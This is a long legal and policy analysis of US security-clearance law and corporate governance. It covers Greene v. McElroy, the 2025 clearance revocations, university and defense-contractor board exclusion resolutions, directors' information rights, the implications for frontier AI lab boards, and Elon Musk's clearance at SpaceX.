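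The Secretary of the Navy reviewed the file again the following year. The D.C. Circuit's *Greene v. McElroy* (1958) reproduces his letter of April 17, 1953, in which he told ERCO's president that Greene's continued access was "inconsistent with the best interests of National security." ERCO dismissed Greene, who was earning $18,000 a year plus bonuses. Another board upheld the Secretary's decision in 1954. The government called no witnesses at Greene's hearings, and the boards relied on reports from informants whom he could not question.

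Officials applying today's guidelines would treat the Soviet meetings much as the boards did. Contact with foreign officials would raise a concern, and evidence of an ordinary commercial purpose would help to mitigate it. Within fifteen months, officials reached opposite conclusions about the same executive and largely the same conduct, which shows that the rules alone do little to determine the outcome.

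In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the company had discharged Greene solely because his clearance had been revoked, and that his profession was now closed to him for all practical purposes. The Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's job through a proceeding that denied him the right to confront and cross-examine witnesses. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a proceeding if one of them had authorized it. Two years later, in a case about a cook barred from a naval gun factory, the Court also described *Greene* as decided on the ground that explicit authorization was absent.

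The decision therefore restrained the Defense Department more than it restrained the President. Greene did not win the right to compensation for his lost earnings until 1964.

### Hearing rights

President Eisenhower supplied the missing authorization in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which remains one of the legal foundations of the NISPOM. He gave contractors' employees most of the procedural protections Greene had lacked, although he could have authorized the old procedure instead.

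Before a final refusal or revocation, the employee receives a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits. The employee can reply, appear in person with a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine adverse witnesses. The final decision must include a finding on each allegation. Under the order, the decision is "in no sense" a determination about the employee's loyalty.

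This procedure has exceptions. The government can withhold the identity of a confidential informant who supplies intelligence, and can use a statement from a witness who is dead or seriously ill. The head of a department can also deny a hearing by personally determining that the normal procedure would endanger national security, and cannot delegate that decision.

For most contractors, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals conducts the hearing. The government has to prove any facts the applicant disputes, and the applicant then has to show why a clearance would still be clearly consistent with the national interest. The losing side can appeal to a board that reviews the decision for errors and takes no new evidence.

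The office publishes its decisions under case numbers rather than names. A lab can use them to learn how judges reason, but not to estimate how often the government refuses executives. Most successful applicants never reach a hearing, so the decisions overrepresent people with problems. They also omit executives who withdrew and directors whom boards excluded because an application looked hopeless.

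### What a court will review

An executive who loses before the appeal board is unlikely to win in court, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. He had been able to respond to the denial, but the Supreme Court held that a federal personnel board could not then review its substance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision is a prediction about future behavior that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess.

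Lower courts have applied this reasoning to their own review of clearance decisions. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that it could not hear even constitutional claims attacking the basis for a revocation, because it found no manageable standard for judging such decisions, at least until Congress supplies one. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, from a Stanford Law Review symposium, contends that *Lee* turned executive discretion into "near-total immunity."

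The same appeals court has permitted some claims about how officials reach their decisions. In *Greenberg* (1993), it agreed to consider whether questions put to clearance holders violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination. In *Rattigan* (2012), it allowed a discrimination claim about employees who had knowingly given false information to security officials. Neither case required a judge to decide whether someone deserved a clearance.

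The distinction between challenging the clearance process and challenging the merits of a decision can produce harsh results. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a naturalized citizen, was a physicist at a contractor-run nuclear laboratory who had publicly criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008, and a senior official certified that a hearing would endanger national security. El-Ganayni argued that the revocation was retaliation for his speech. The Third Circuit recognized that courts can hear constitutional challenges to the process, but it would not examine the department's motive because that would have meant reviewing the merits of the revocation.

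Courts still disagree about whether *Egan* removes their power over a case or only restricts what they may review. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit took the latter view, calling the limit "nonjurisdictional," according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The court still ruled against the employee, who alleged retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination.

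### The revocations of 2025

President Trump bypassed the usual process in 2025. In March he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including former President Biden and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented an intelligence whistleblower. In August the Director of National Intelligence named 37 more people, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). These prominent cases don't represent the normal workings of a system in which roughly 2.95 million people held clearances in October 2019.

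The case of Chris Krebs comes closest to involving a company's board. Trump dismissed him as head of the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020, after Krebs vouched for the security of that year's election. By 2025, Krebs was chief intelligence and public policy officer of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. On April 9 of that year, Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, that revoked his clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. It also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him. The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025) reported that the memorandum named SentinelOne and that the suspensions would last until officials reviewed whether the clearances should continue.

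SentinelOne responded that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within about a week. *Trump vs. Krebs and the Sound of Silence* (Uren, 2025) says the memorandum forced him out. That seems right about the memorandum as a whole, but its action on clearances may have been the least important part. SentinelOne could have managed without its few clearance holders, whereas a presidential order to investigate an executive would worry any company that sells to the government.

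Trump also issued orders that suspended clearances at several law firms whose clients or causes he disliked. The orders also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Four firms sued, and all won permanent injunctions. By the time of *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court to consider one of the orders had blocked it in full.

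Zaid won a preliminary injunction against the revocation of his security clearance in December 2025. Judge Amir Ali accepted that he could not decide whether Zaid deserved a clearance. But Zaid could challenge the lack of any process, because the government admitted that no agency had assessed him individually. Ali found that the revocation probably violated the First Amendment, because the sole reason for it was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. He found that it probably also violated due process and the right to counsel.

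The due process finding depended on facts that might be absent from another executive's case. Zaid had to show both that the revocation damaged his career and that the government had stigmatized him. He could do so because Trump had called him a "sleazeball" and officials had publicly accused him and others of abusing public trust. Ali accepted that a revocation does not by itself show reputational harm, so an executive whose clearance the government revoked quietly would have a weaker claim.

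The government restored Zaid's clearance while it appealed. However, it left open the possibility of agencies trying to revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

The D.C. Circuit heard the Zaid and law firm appeals on May 14, 2026. The government's lawyer argued that courts could not review a president's revocation of a clearance, whatever the reason, including race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The judges questioned whether the law firm orders were a defensible use of the clearance power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). No ruling had surfaced by early December. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*,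 Clayton Bailey, a former Justice Department lawyer, gave the clearance revocations a slightly better chance of surviving than other parts of the orders.

In August 2026 the administration revoked another clearance, that of former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, after claiming that he had disclosed sensitive information about a jet given by Qatar. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). His case could be harder for the courts than Zaid's, because officials normally revoke clearances over allegations like mishandling secrets.

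### Could a president remove a company's leader?

A president cannot dismiss a private company's chief executive by revoking their clearance, but doing so can make it harder for the board to keep them. If the company has a facility clearance, the board would have to appoint a new chief executive or transfer final authority over operations to someone else with a clearance, or risk losing the company's classified work.

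How much pressure this creates depends on the company's business. ERCO's contracts required it to keep people without clearances off the premises, so it could hardly keep Greene as general manager. A lab that earns nearly all its money from commercial customers could give up its facility clearance and keep its chief executive, but a company that launches spy satellites would have to abandon much of its business to do the same.

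A president could increase the pressure by suspending every clearance at the company, as Trump ordered for SentinelOne. None of its existing staff could then fill the three posts that always require a clearance, which could stop the company's classified work without any finding against the company. This is an inference from the NISPOM, since Trump's order did not mention facility clearances.

Excluded directors are less exposed because they have no clearance to lose. Officials could still decide that a director's position is too influential for exclusion, require a clearance, and then refuse it. They would have to judge the director's powers as well as the person. The Pentagon can also penalize a company without changing anyone's clearance, as it did with Anthropic. Courts reached different results in that dispute (Ahmadi, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*, 2026; Law360,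 *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

The government has a serious case for broad discretion. The Constitution makes the President responsible for protecting military secrets, and a leak cannot be undone. Officials may have good reasons to distrust an executive but be unable to reveal them in court without exposing a source. They also have to act on suspicion, while courts are used to requiring proof. If alleging a bad motive were enough to open the government's file, many people who lost a clearance would allege one. In its February 2026 brief in the Zaid appeal, the Justice Department argued that these decisions belong to the executive branch and that courts may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026).

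These arguments are much stronger for a trained adjudicator's decision about an individual than for a list of names. If nobody assessed the person, a court has no expert prediction to defer to. The memorandum against Zaid relied on the "national interest" and did not mention national security. Ali treated the national interest as a broader and vaguer idea.

As the district courts have applied the law, a president may not summarily revoke an executive's clearance as punishment for speech. *Greene* adds little protection, because the problem in 1953 was the lack of authorization from the President or Congress, and in these cases the President gave the order himself. Executive Order 10865 still entitles a contractor's employee to a hearing, but a president can amend it. Congress could provide firmer protection by writing hearing rights and a standard of review into a statute, which the opinion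 in *Lee* expressly leaves open.

The greatest weakness of the present limits is that they mostly concern procedure. An administration that wanted to remove a chief executive who had criticized it could open an ordinary investigation, find a foreign investment or an omission on an old form, and issue a detailed statement of reasons. The executive would get a hearing, and an administrative judge might reject a flimsy case. But if the revocation survived the appeal board, under *Lee* a court in Washington probably could not consider whether the stated reason was the real one.

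## Universities, nonprofits and listed contractors that already exclude directors

Most outside directors never go through a clearance investigation, because their boards exclude them. The best record of how boards do this comes from public universities. A state university that does classified research for the Pentagon needs a facility clearance like any other contractor, and its regents or trustees are its governing board. Many of these boards publish their papers, which contain what they promised the government but much less about what the excluded members later learned.

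These organizations usually name a small set of people, often called the managerial group, to hold clearances. The board delegates the protection of classified information to that group and excludes all other board members from access to it.

### Four university boards

The Oregon State University Board of Trustees' *Resolution Regarding Classified Information for the U.S. Department of Defense* (2015) uses the traditional form. Three newer texts are the University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (2026), the Montana Board of Regents' *Exclusion Resolution* (2026) and the University of California Board of Regents' *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026). Only the California document records a vote. The others are the versions university officials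 put before their boards.

| Board | Posts that require clearances | Excluded board members |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon State University Board of Trustees, October 2015 | Six, including the board chair | Twelve trustees, by name |
| University of Michigan Board of Regents, May 2026 | Seven, including the board's chair and vice chair | Any regent without a clearance, unnamed |
| Montana Board of Regents, July 2026 | Three officer posts, no board members | All ten seats, including the chair and the governor |
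| University of California Board of Regents, July 2026 | Not listed in the resolution | Six regents, by name |

Oregon State's trustees delegate all their duties for protecting classified information under classified contracts, but no others. Michigan's committee makes every operational, administrative and contractual decision about the security of the university's classified access. Neither delegation expressly covers the decision whether to do classified research. Regents who objected to weapons research could presumably still vote to end it, even without knowing the details.

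Michigan's regents went through two versions in about a month. They approved the first on April 24, between meetings, because of an "imminent deadline", according to the University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Report of Emergency Action Taken* (2026). That version made the chair of the board the senior management official, with another regent, Katherine White, serving in the interim. The May version gave the post to the university's president. In a cover note, Arthur Lupia, the vice president for research, called the new text a "definitive direction" from the senior DCSA official in Detroit. He did not explain what was wrong with the first version, but the NISPOM requires the senior management official to be an employee, and elected regents ordinarily are not employees.

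The May text also lacks a declaration that the regulation requires. It bars uncleared regents from access to classified information, but it does not state that they are in no position to harm classified work. If DCSA directed the wording as well as the structure, its field office accepted a resolution with only half of the required content.

In their resolution, Montana's regents describe the board as having "full authority and control" over the state's university system. They also declare that none of the board's ten members, including the governor, holds a position from which they could adversely affect classified work, even though the ten together hold that full authority. Montana may still comply with the regulation, because the prescribed wording applies to each member individually.

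The Montana Board of Regents also excludes its chair, whom the Department of Defense manual would require to hold a clearance. Its *Request For Authorization to Exclude Certain Officers and Directors from Personnel Security* (2026) presents the exclusion as an assurance to the department that board members will not see classified material disclosed to the Missoula campus. In 2015, by contrast, the secretary of Oregon State's board told trustees that their chair had to obtain a clearance but the rest did not.

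In July 2024, the University of California regents considered a resolution excluding their new chair, Janet Reilly, until she received a clearance. Their secretary called it a "standard resolution", and Reilly abstained. The five-minute meeting also covered pay ranges for senior managers across the university, according to the minutes of the University of California Board of Regents' *Governance Committee* (2024).

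That resolution reverses the regulation's reasoning. It says that, "as a consequence of this Resolution", Reilly did not hold a position from which she could harm classified work. Under the NISPOM, exclusion is supposed to be safe because the position already lacks that power, and a board cannot remove a chair's powers merely by declaring them gone.

A standing rule does take some of those powers away, though. The University of California Board of Regents' *Regents Policy 1600* (2012) lists seven key posts, including the governor, the lieutenant governor and the board chair, and provides that an uncleared person in one of them "shall not participate in any decision" about protecting classified information. A company that wanted to exclude an influential director could adopt a similar recusal rule, which would make the promise to the government at least partly true.

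The regents whom California excluded in July 2026 do not appear to have objected. All twelve recorded votes on the full board were in favor, including those of five of the six excluded regents.

### Keeping the resolutions current, and the board informed

Excluding regents by name requires regular updates because board membership changes. In Kansas, the regents delegate authority over top-secret projects to a Security Executive Committee at each of two universities. The regents have to update the resolutions whenever the membership of the board or the university's staff changes, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State*. The University of Missouri System's *Security of Classified Materials* sets out its managerial group and the delegation in permanent rules. Montana's text automatically applies to future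 members and excludes a student regent who had not yet been chosen.

The Kansas regents also receive an annual update from the two universities' leaders. Before giving his update, Kirk Schulz of Kansas State University joked that the regents would be "amazed at the lack of concrete content". His remark is one of the few public descriptions of what an excluded board hears.

Some boards designate at least one of their own members for a clearance. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Security Clearance Exclusion of Trustees and Officers* designates five senior officers and one "non-excluded member" of the board. That trustee could tell colleagues that a project deserves a closer look, but not why if the reason was classified. Michigan's May text provides for two such regents, and Montana's provides for none. If something went wrong in Montana's classified research, every cleared person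 who knew about it would work for the university, and the board would depend on them to describe the problem in unclassified terms.

### Research organizations that live on classified work

An institution can easily exclude most of its board when secret research is a small part of its work. It was harder for Johns Hopkins University, whose Applied Physics Laboratory did nearly $1 billion of research for the Missile Defense Agency, intelligence agencies and others. The university's president, Ronald Daniels, oversaw the laboratory and was Canadian. According to *The DoD, Johns Hopkins, and a Canadian*, a short item on the trade blog ClearanceJobs, the university kept its government funding by putting the laboratory into an LLC and having the chairman of its trustees oversee it. If that account is right, Daniels remained president but no longer oversaw the laboratory.

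RAND, MITRE, the Aerospace Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) are independent nonprofits that do research for the government, much of it on national security. Classified work is a major part of what they do, which makes them closer to defense contractors than to universities. But as of early December 2026, no known bylaw at any of the four required every trustee to hold a clearance. Officials could presumably let their boards exclude most trustees from access to classified information, as they do for other corporations.

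RAND probably excludes at least one trustee. RAND's *Board of Trustees* lists Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, and only US citizens are eligible for an ordinary clearance. Unless Bildt is also a US citizen, which seems unlikely, he can sit on the board only as an excluded trustee. This is an inference from his biography, and RAND has not confirmed it.

The rest of RAND's board comes from mixed backgrounds. Its chair, Michael Leiter, used to direct the National Counterterrorism Center. In April 2026, RAND (2026) announced the election of three trustees: a former director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a former head of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and a retired chief executive of the bank BMO. According to the announcement, trustees make sure that RAND carries out its mission, uses its resources prudently and fulfills its purpose as a nonprofit.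 A retired banker can do much of this work without access to classified information.

The Aerospace Corporation's trustees have more explicit control. They meet quarterly, elect the officers, set policy for the company's federally funded research center and direct its general management, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Board of Trustees*. Most have held senior posts in defense, space or intelligence. They include a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former general counsel of both the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. Others are professors, and one is a technology investor. The qualifications the company publishes in *Board of Trustees* do not include a clearance.

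The same background is common at the other two. MITRE's *Our Board of Trustees* lists Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, and Michael Huerta, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration. IDA's *Adm. Charles A. Richard, USN (Ret.)* profiles an executive who once led US Strategic Command, but his career doesn't show what IDA asks of its trustees.

A former general may not hold a current clearance, because eligibility depends on a present need and can lapse after someone leaves government. But a former general has passed investigations before and is likely to pass another. An organization that recruits mostly from this pool can have many trustees with clearances without requiring them in its bylaws. This recruiting may affect who governs the organization more than any exclusion resolution would, and it would be almost invisible in the documents.

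### Cleared committees at defense contractors

Listed defense companies have a different arrangement that keeps several outside directors informed. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, has a Classified Business and Security Committee. The *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), as amended on October 9, requires at least three members, all independent directors with "appropriate security clearance credentials". Officers and employees may not join. One member must also sit on the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts.

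The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of Lockheed's classified business. It also reviews controls on classified programs, insider threats, supplier security and the results of government inspections. Its charter also covers the effect of artificial intelligence on classified programs. The committee can investigate anything within its remit and hire advisers at the company's expense. It must meet at least twice a year, and it met three times in 2025, half as often as the full board, according to Lockheed Martin's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026).

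The committee has to report its actions at the next board meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level", so the full board hears less than the committee does. The board can then revise most of those actions, although a director without a clearance may not know what they were for. For example, an uncleared director might learn that a program is late and over budget, and vote on whether to spend more, without learning what the program builds.

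Even the committee does not see everything, because some programs have special access lists on top of the ordinary clearance levels. Lockheed promises to request access for the committee when its duties require it, but the government decides whether to grant it, and the charter does not require members to maintain it continuously. Management could therefore handle a problem in one of these programs without the committee until someone decided that the committee needed to know. The committee also does not have to establish that the company's financial statements are complete where they concern classified work.

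In March the committee had five members. Its chair, General Joseph Dunford, has since left the board, and the current charter page lists the other four as Heather Wilson, John Aquilino, John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington. Wilson was Secretary of the Air Force and Aquilino was an admiral, but Donovan came from AT&T and Yarrington from Chevron, so a business career evidently doesn't prevent a director from getting a clearance. Yarrington also chairs the audit committee, so at least one person can compare the classified business with the accounts.

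These four were among the nine directors Lockheed put forward for election in May 2026. James Taiclet, the chairman and chief executive, needs a clearance under the government's guidance, so at least five of the nine probably hold clearances. The status of the other four is not public. On this evidence, a company with a large classified business has a mostly cleared board, while universities that do a little classified research exclude most or all of their board members.

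Lockheed's proxy statement, the document that a listed company sends to shareholders before they vote, describes its lead independent director, Thomas Falk, as an ex officio member of every board committee with "oversight of all matters before the Board". But it does not list him among the members of the classified committee, whose charter requires members to have clearances. If Falk has no clearance, his oversight does not extend to that committee. Lockheed directors also commonly attend meetings of committees they do not belong to, but an uncleared director could not attend the classified committee's meetings while it discussed secrets.

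The NISPOM's rules on officers and directors do not require a committee like Lockheed's, which exists because the company wanted outside directors to check management. An American-owned company whose chief executive also chairs the board could satisfy the rules with that person as its only cleared director. Every other director would then depend on the chief executive's account of classified work.

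Cubic, another defense contractor, adopted a weaker version. The charter of its Classified Business Oversight Committee let executives hold up to a third of the seats, although an independent director had to chair it. The charter stated that it "may be necessary or desirable" for members to hold clearances, but did not require it. An uncleared member of such a committee could review budgets and inspection schedules, but would have to leave when classified information was discussed, which would be much of the committee's work.

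### A director's right to information

Excluding a director is hard to reconcile with ordinary company law. Lockheed is a Maryland corporation, but Delaware law matters more here because Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a director examine a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position, which clearly includes finding out what the company is building for an intelligence agency. If the company resists, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

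Delaware's courts read a director's right to company information broadly but accept some limits. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a dispute over a company's legal advice, the Court of Chancery recognized three situations in which a board may withhold privileged material from a director: the director agreed to the limit in advance, the board openly formed a committee to handle the matter, or the director became the company's adversary. A cleared committee resembles the second situation. A director who votes for their own exclusion, as five of California's regents did, arguably fits the first.

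A company can defend withholding classified information from a director more easily than withholding legal advice, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Giving classified information to an uncleared director would breach the NISPOM, and the person who did it might commit a crime, so a Delaware judge would almost certainly not order the company to do it.

An exclusion resolution covers only classified information, so an excluded director keeps the right to everything else, including the unclassified parts of a contract, its revenue, the number of engineers assigned to it and any employee complaint about the ethics of the work. Managers may be tempted to treat a whole project as off limits because part of it is secret. A director who knows the law can insist on seeing the rest, and a board could make this easier by requiring management to prepare an unclassified summary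 of every classified contract.

A majority could use exclusion against a dissenter. Because the company proposes whom to exclude, a chief executive with a friendly majority could request clearances for two allies and leave a critic uninformed. The critic could go to court over unclassified records but would have little chance of obtaining a clearance that way.

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. In Delaware they can be personally liable if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. The state's supreme court applied this standard strictly in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. For that ruling, the court accepted the complaint's allegations that the board had no committee and no regular process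 for monitoring food safety, the company's central risk.

Excluded directors cannot monitor classified work themselves, but the law does not require every director to do so. A Delaware board may act through committees, and its members may rely in good faith on a committee's reports. Uncleared directors who set up a cleared committee, read its reports and follow up on anything alarming have probably done their duty. The committee therefore protects the other directors from lawsuits and gives the company some independent oversight of its classified work.

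This protection would be weaker if the only cleared director were the chief executive. The other directors could still rely on the chief executive's reports in good faith. But if the main risk were that the chief executive was hiding something, none of them could check, and a court might ask why they had not sought a clearance for an independent director.

### How well this fits a frontier lab

The university model fits an AI lab with one or two classified contracts fairly well. Every director could still oversee most of what the board governs, including the commercial models, the budget and the safety policies. A cleared chair and chief executive could handle the classified work with a few employees. The main drawback, which Kansas regents already accept, is that uncleared directors would be approving work that nobody could fully describe to them. This would matter more at an AI lab than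 at a university. A regent can oversee a university well without knowing what one laboratory does for the Navy, but a director who joined an AI lab's board to keep its models out of weapons would need to know what the classified work involved.

Excluding directors would suit AI companies much less well if the government extended the rule to model weights, though how much less depends on what becomes secret. If only the weights were classified, excluded directors might lose surprisingly little. Rather than inspect the weights, directors judge a model from test results, incident reports and conversations with staff, all of which could stay unclassified. Delegations like the universities' would still take some important decisions away from the full board. Authority over the security of classified information covers a few research projects at Michigan, but at an AI lab it could cover which data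 centers may hold the company's main product, which employees may work on it and whether anyone outside may have a copy.

If the test results and training methods were classified too, an excluded director could hardly oversee the company. Lockheed's uncleared directors have plenty to oversee, since the company discusses the F-35 fighter and the Patriot missile in its proxy statement. Lockheed leaves artificial intelligence and cybersecurity to the full board and sends only the classified parts to the committee. That division works when the classified part is limited. An AI lab's uncleared directors could still read about its released models, but the decisions that most need a board concern the unreleased ones.

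Officials would probably not accept a board of excluded directors in that situation. A university board can usually promise honestly that a regent who votes on tuition and hospitals cannot harm classified work. A lab's director votes on computing budgets, release dates and the choice of chief executive, and almost all of these would affect the protected model. The lab would then need more cleared directors, as Lockheed has, and might start recruiting people like the Aerospace Corporation's trustees. Foreign directors would lose influence first, even if they understood the technology well.

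A cleared committee would be the obvious compromise, and labs could build on existing committees, such as the one that oversees safety at OpenAI. But copying Lockheed's charter would create a new problem. If two of a lab's seven directors had clearances and concluded from a classified test that a new model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the other five only that they advised against it. Under rules like Lockheed's, the full board can normally overturn a committee's decision, so the other five could outvote them without knowing what the test found. If the lab gave the committee the final say instead, two people would control its most important product, and their colleagues could not tell whether they were using that power well.

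## Founder-controlled companies and cleared subsidiaries

If a founder runs the company and can replace its directors, the board can hardly promise the government that the founder cannot harm classified work. Founders often keep this much power after taking a company public because their own shares carry extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Among frontier labs, Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a bare majority of the votes on most matters.

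### Why a controlling founder is hard to exclude

A founder who is chief executive needs a clearance because the senior management official always needs one, and a founder who chairs the board needs one under the Defense Department's guidance. A founder who gives up both posts avoids both requirements and may lose little control, since someone with most of the votes can choose directors who will appoint an agreeable chief executive.

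The rule is less clear about a founder who has only voting power. Such a founder is not obviously an "official" of the company, which is the NISPOM's term for people who belong on the list. But the Defense Department's manual directs DCSA to process anyone who exercises management authority, including shareholders. A founder who only votes at the annual meeting may not exercise such authority, while one who calls the chief executive every week with instructions probably does, even without a title.

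In 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and sat on Alphabet's board. Neither was chair or chief executive, and neither had a majority alone, so officials could treat them as two influential directors or as one controlling owner. The NISPOM's rules on key management personnel don't cover how to count shareholders who usually vote together.

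An exclusion resolution is also a weak safeguard against a controlling founder, because the directors who pass it depend on the founder for their seats. If the founder later demanded to know what a secret project was for, the directors would have to refuse, and the founder could replace them at the next election.

### How Musk got his clearance

Musk has all of these powers at SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he founded, where he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus from just before the company went public in June, put his expected share of the votes at about 82.4%. Most of those votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect 51% of the directors as a separate class. Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or his leadership posts,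 and he was to own 91.6% of them, so in practice nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

SpaceX also depends on its clearances. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. That year it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's national security launch program, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The prospectus warns, without mentioning Musk, that SpaceX could lose classified contracts if it fails to maintain its facility clearances or the personnel clearances of "certain of our employees."

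Most public information about Musk's clearance comes from two newspaper investigations published in December 2024, both of which relied heavily on unnamed sources. The New York Times' investigation is available as Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews*. According to its sources, Musk held a Secret clearance until about 2018, when SpaceX applied for a Top Secret clearance for him. DCSA took more than two years to approve it, over twice the average. The marijuana episode happened during that time, and officials also worried about Musk's business interests in China, where Tesla has a factory, but they still cleared him. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites* dates the Top Secret clearance to 2022.

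The reporting does not show how SpaceX met the rule before then. While Musk held only a Secret clearance, SpaceX should not have had a Top Secret facility clearance unless officials treated another executive as the senior management official or let the board exclude Musk from Top Secret access.

The government gave SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, a Top Secret clearance despite foreign ties and drug use that would trouble an adjudicator. That clearance met the ordinary requirement for a chief executive and chair. The case is unusual because some of SpaceX's work requires more than a Top Secret clearance.

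### The programs Musk could not see

SpaceX's lawyers advised senior executives not to seek higher access for Musk, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024). He would have had to answer questions about his drug use and his contacts with foreign nationals. The lawyers feared he could lose the clearance he already had because of his answers, according to summaries of the investigation by Fox Business (*Why Elon Musk doesn't have access*) and Dodds (*Elon Musk’s drug use and Putin ties*). All these accounts repeat the Journal's reporting, so they count as one source.

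The advice makes sense because, if Musk had applied and lost his existing clearance, SpaceX would have had an uncleared chief executive and chairman whom it could not remove. Not applying protected the company's facility clearance, but the company had to accept that he could not enter some rooms at its headquarters, as Jalopnik describes it, or learn much about its secret military projects.

The Times instead reported that the Air Force had refused Musk access to its special access programs, which have their own lists of approved people. One Pentagon official attributed the refusal to Musk's foreign investments, his many contacts with foreign officials and a "lack of explanation" for some of those contacts. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, cautioned that a refusal does not necessarily mean officials consider someone a security risk, because access depends on a strict need to know.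 Both reports could be true if the Air Force refused access to its own programs and SpaceX then decided not to apply for access to others, but neither report establishes that sequence.

If Musk is SpaceX's senior management official, the NISPOM requires him to stay fully informed about its classified operations, which he evidently could not do. Officials let SpaceX continue anyway, presumably because the limits on special access programs override a contractor's general duties. A company can therefore have a chief executive who formally satisfies the rule but knows little about its most sensitive work.

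### Whether the separation held

A Pentagon official told the Times that SpaceX executives had assured the Defense Department they kept Musk out of the most sensitive discussions. The official said colleagues still worried that Musk had joined some meetings without the necessary access. No agency had accused him of disclosing classified information.

The separation depended on people who worked for Musk, and nobody could overrule him. According to the prospectus, he was primarily responsible for deciding the other top executives' pay before the public offering. An executive who told him to leave a meeting would have been opposing the person who set their salary.

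Clearance holders must report foreign travel, contacts and drug use, and the Air Force pays SpaceX to employ a team that makes sure they do. The Times' sources said that since at least 2021 Musk and the company had left out some of his meetings with foreign leaders and parts of his itineraries. They also said that he had not reported his drug use, which holders must do even with a prescription. Musk has said that he has one for ketamine. Employees responsible for the rules reportedly let this pass because they feared for their jobs. In November 2024 one of these employees emailed senior executives, accusing them of following rules only when convenient. The human resources department pushed him to leave the same day, and he agreed to resign.

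Musk, his lawyer and SpaceX did not respond to the newspaper before publication. Afterward Musk wrote on X that "deep state traitors" were using the media against him.

By then the government had opened three reviews. The Defense Department's inspector general began one in 2024. The Air Force and the Pentagon's intelligence and security office each began another that November, after questions from members of Congress. Hammer (2024) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked President-elect Trump to set conflict-of-interest rules for Musk, because the transition team's ethics policy did not bind him. In April 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) listed the three reviews among the investigations they considered compromised by Musk's role in the administration. Their document is partisan, and a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone interfered. No findings from the reviews had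 surfaced by early December 2026.

Musk's current access is not public either. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him one of the leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, according to The Brussels Times' *US Defense Secretary gives Elon Musk position within Pentagon* (2026). *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) described this as a return to advising the administration. The appointment suggests that the department's current leaders trust him, but it doesn't establish that SpaceX's engineers can now tell him about every program, because an agency can brief an adviser without changing what he may see at his own company.

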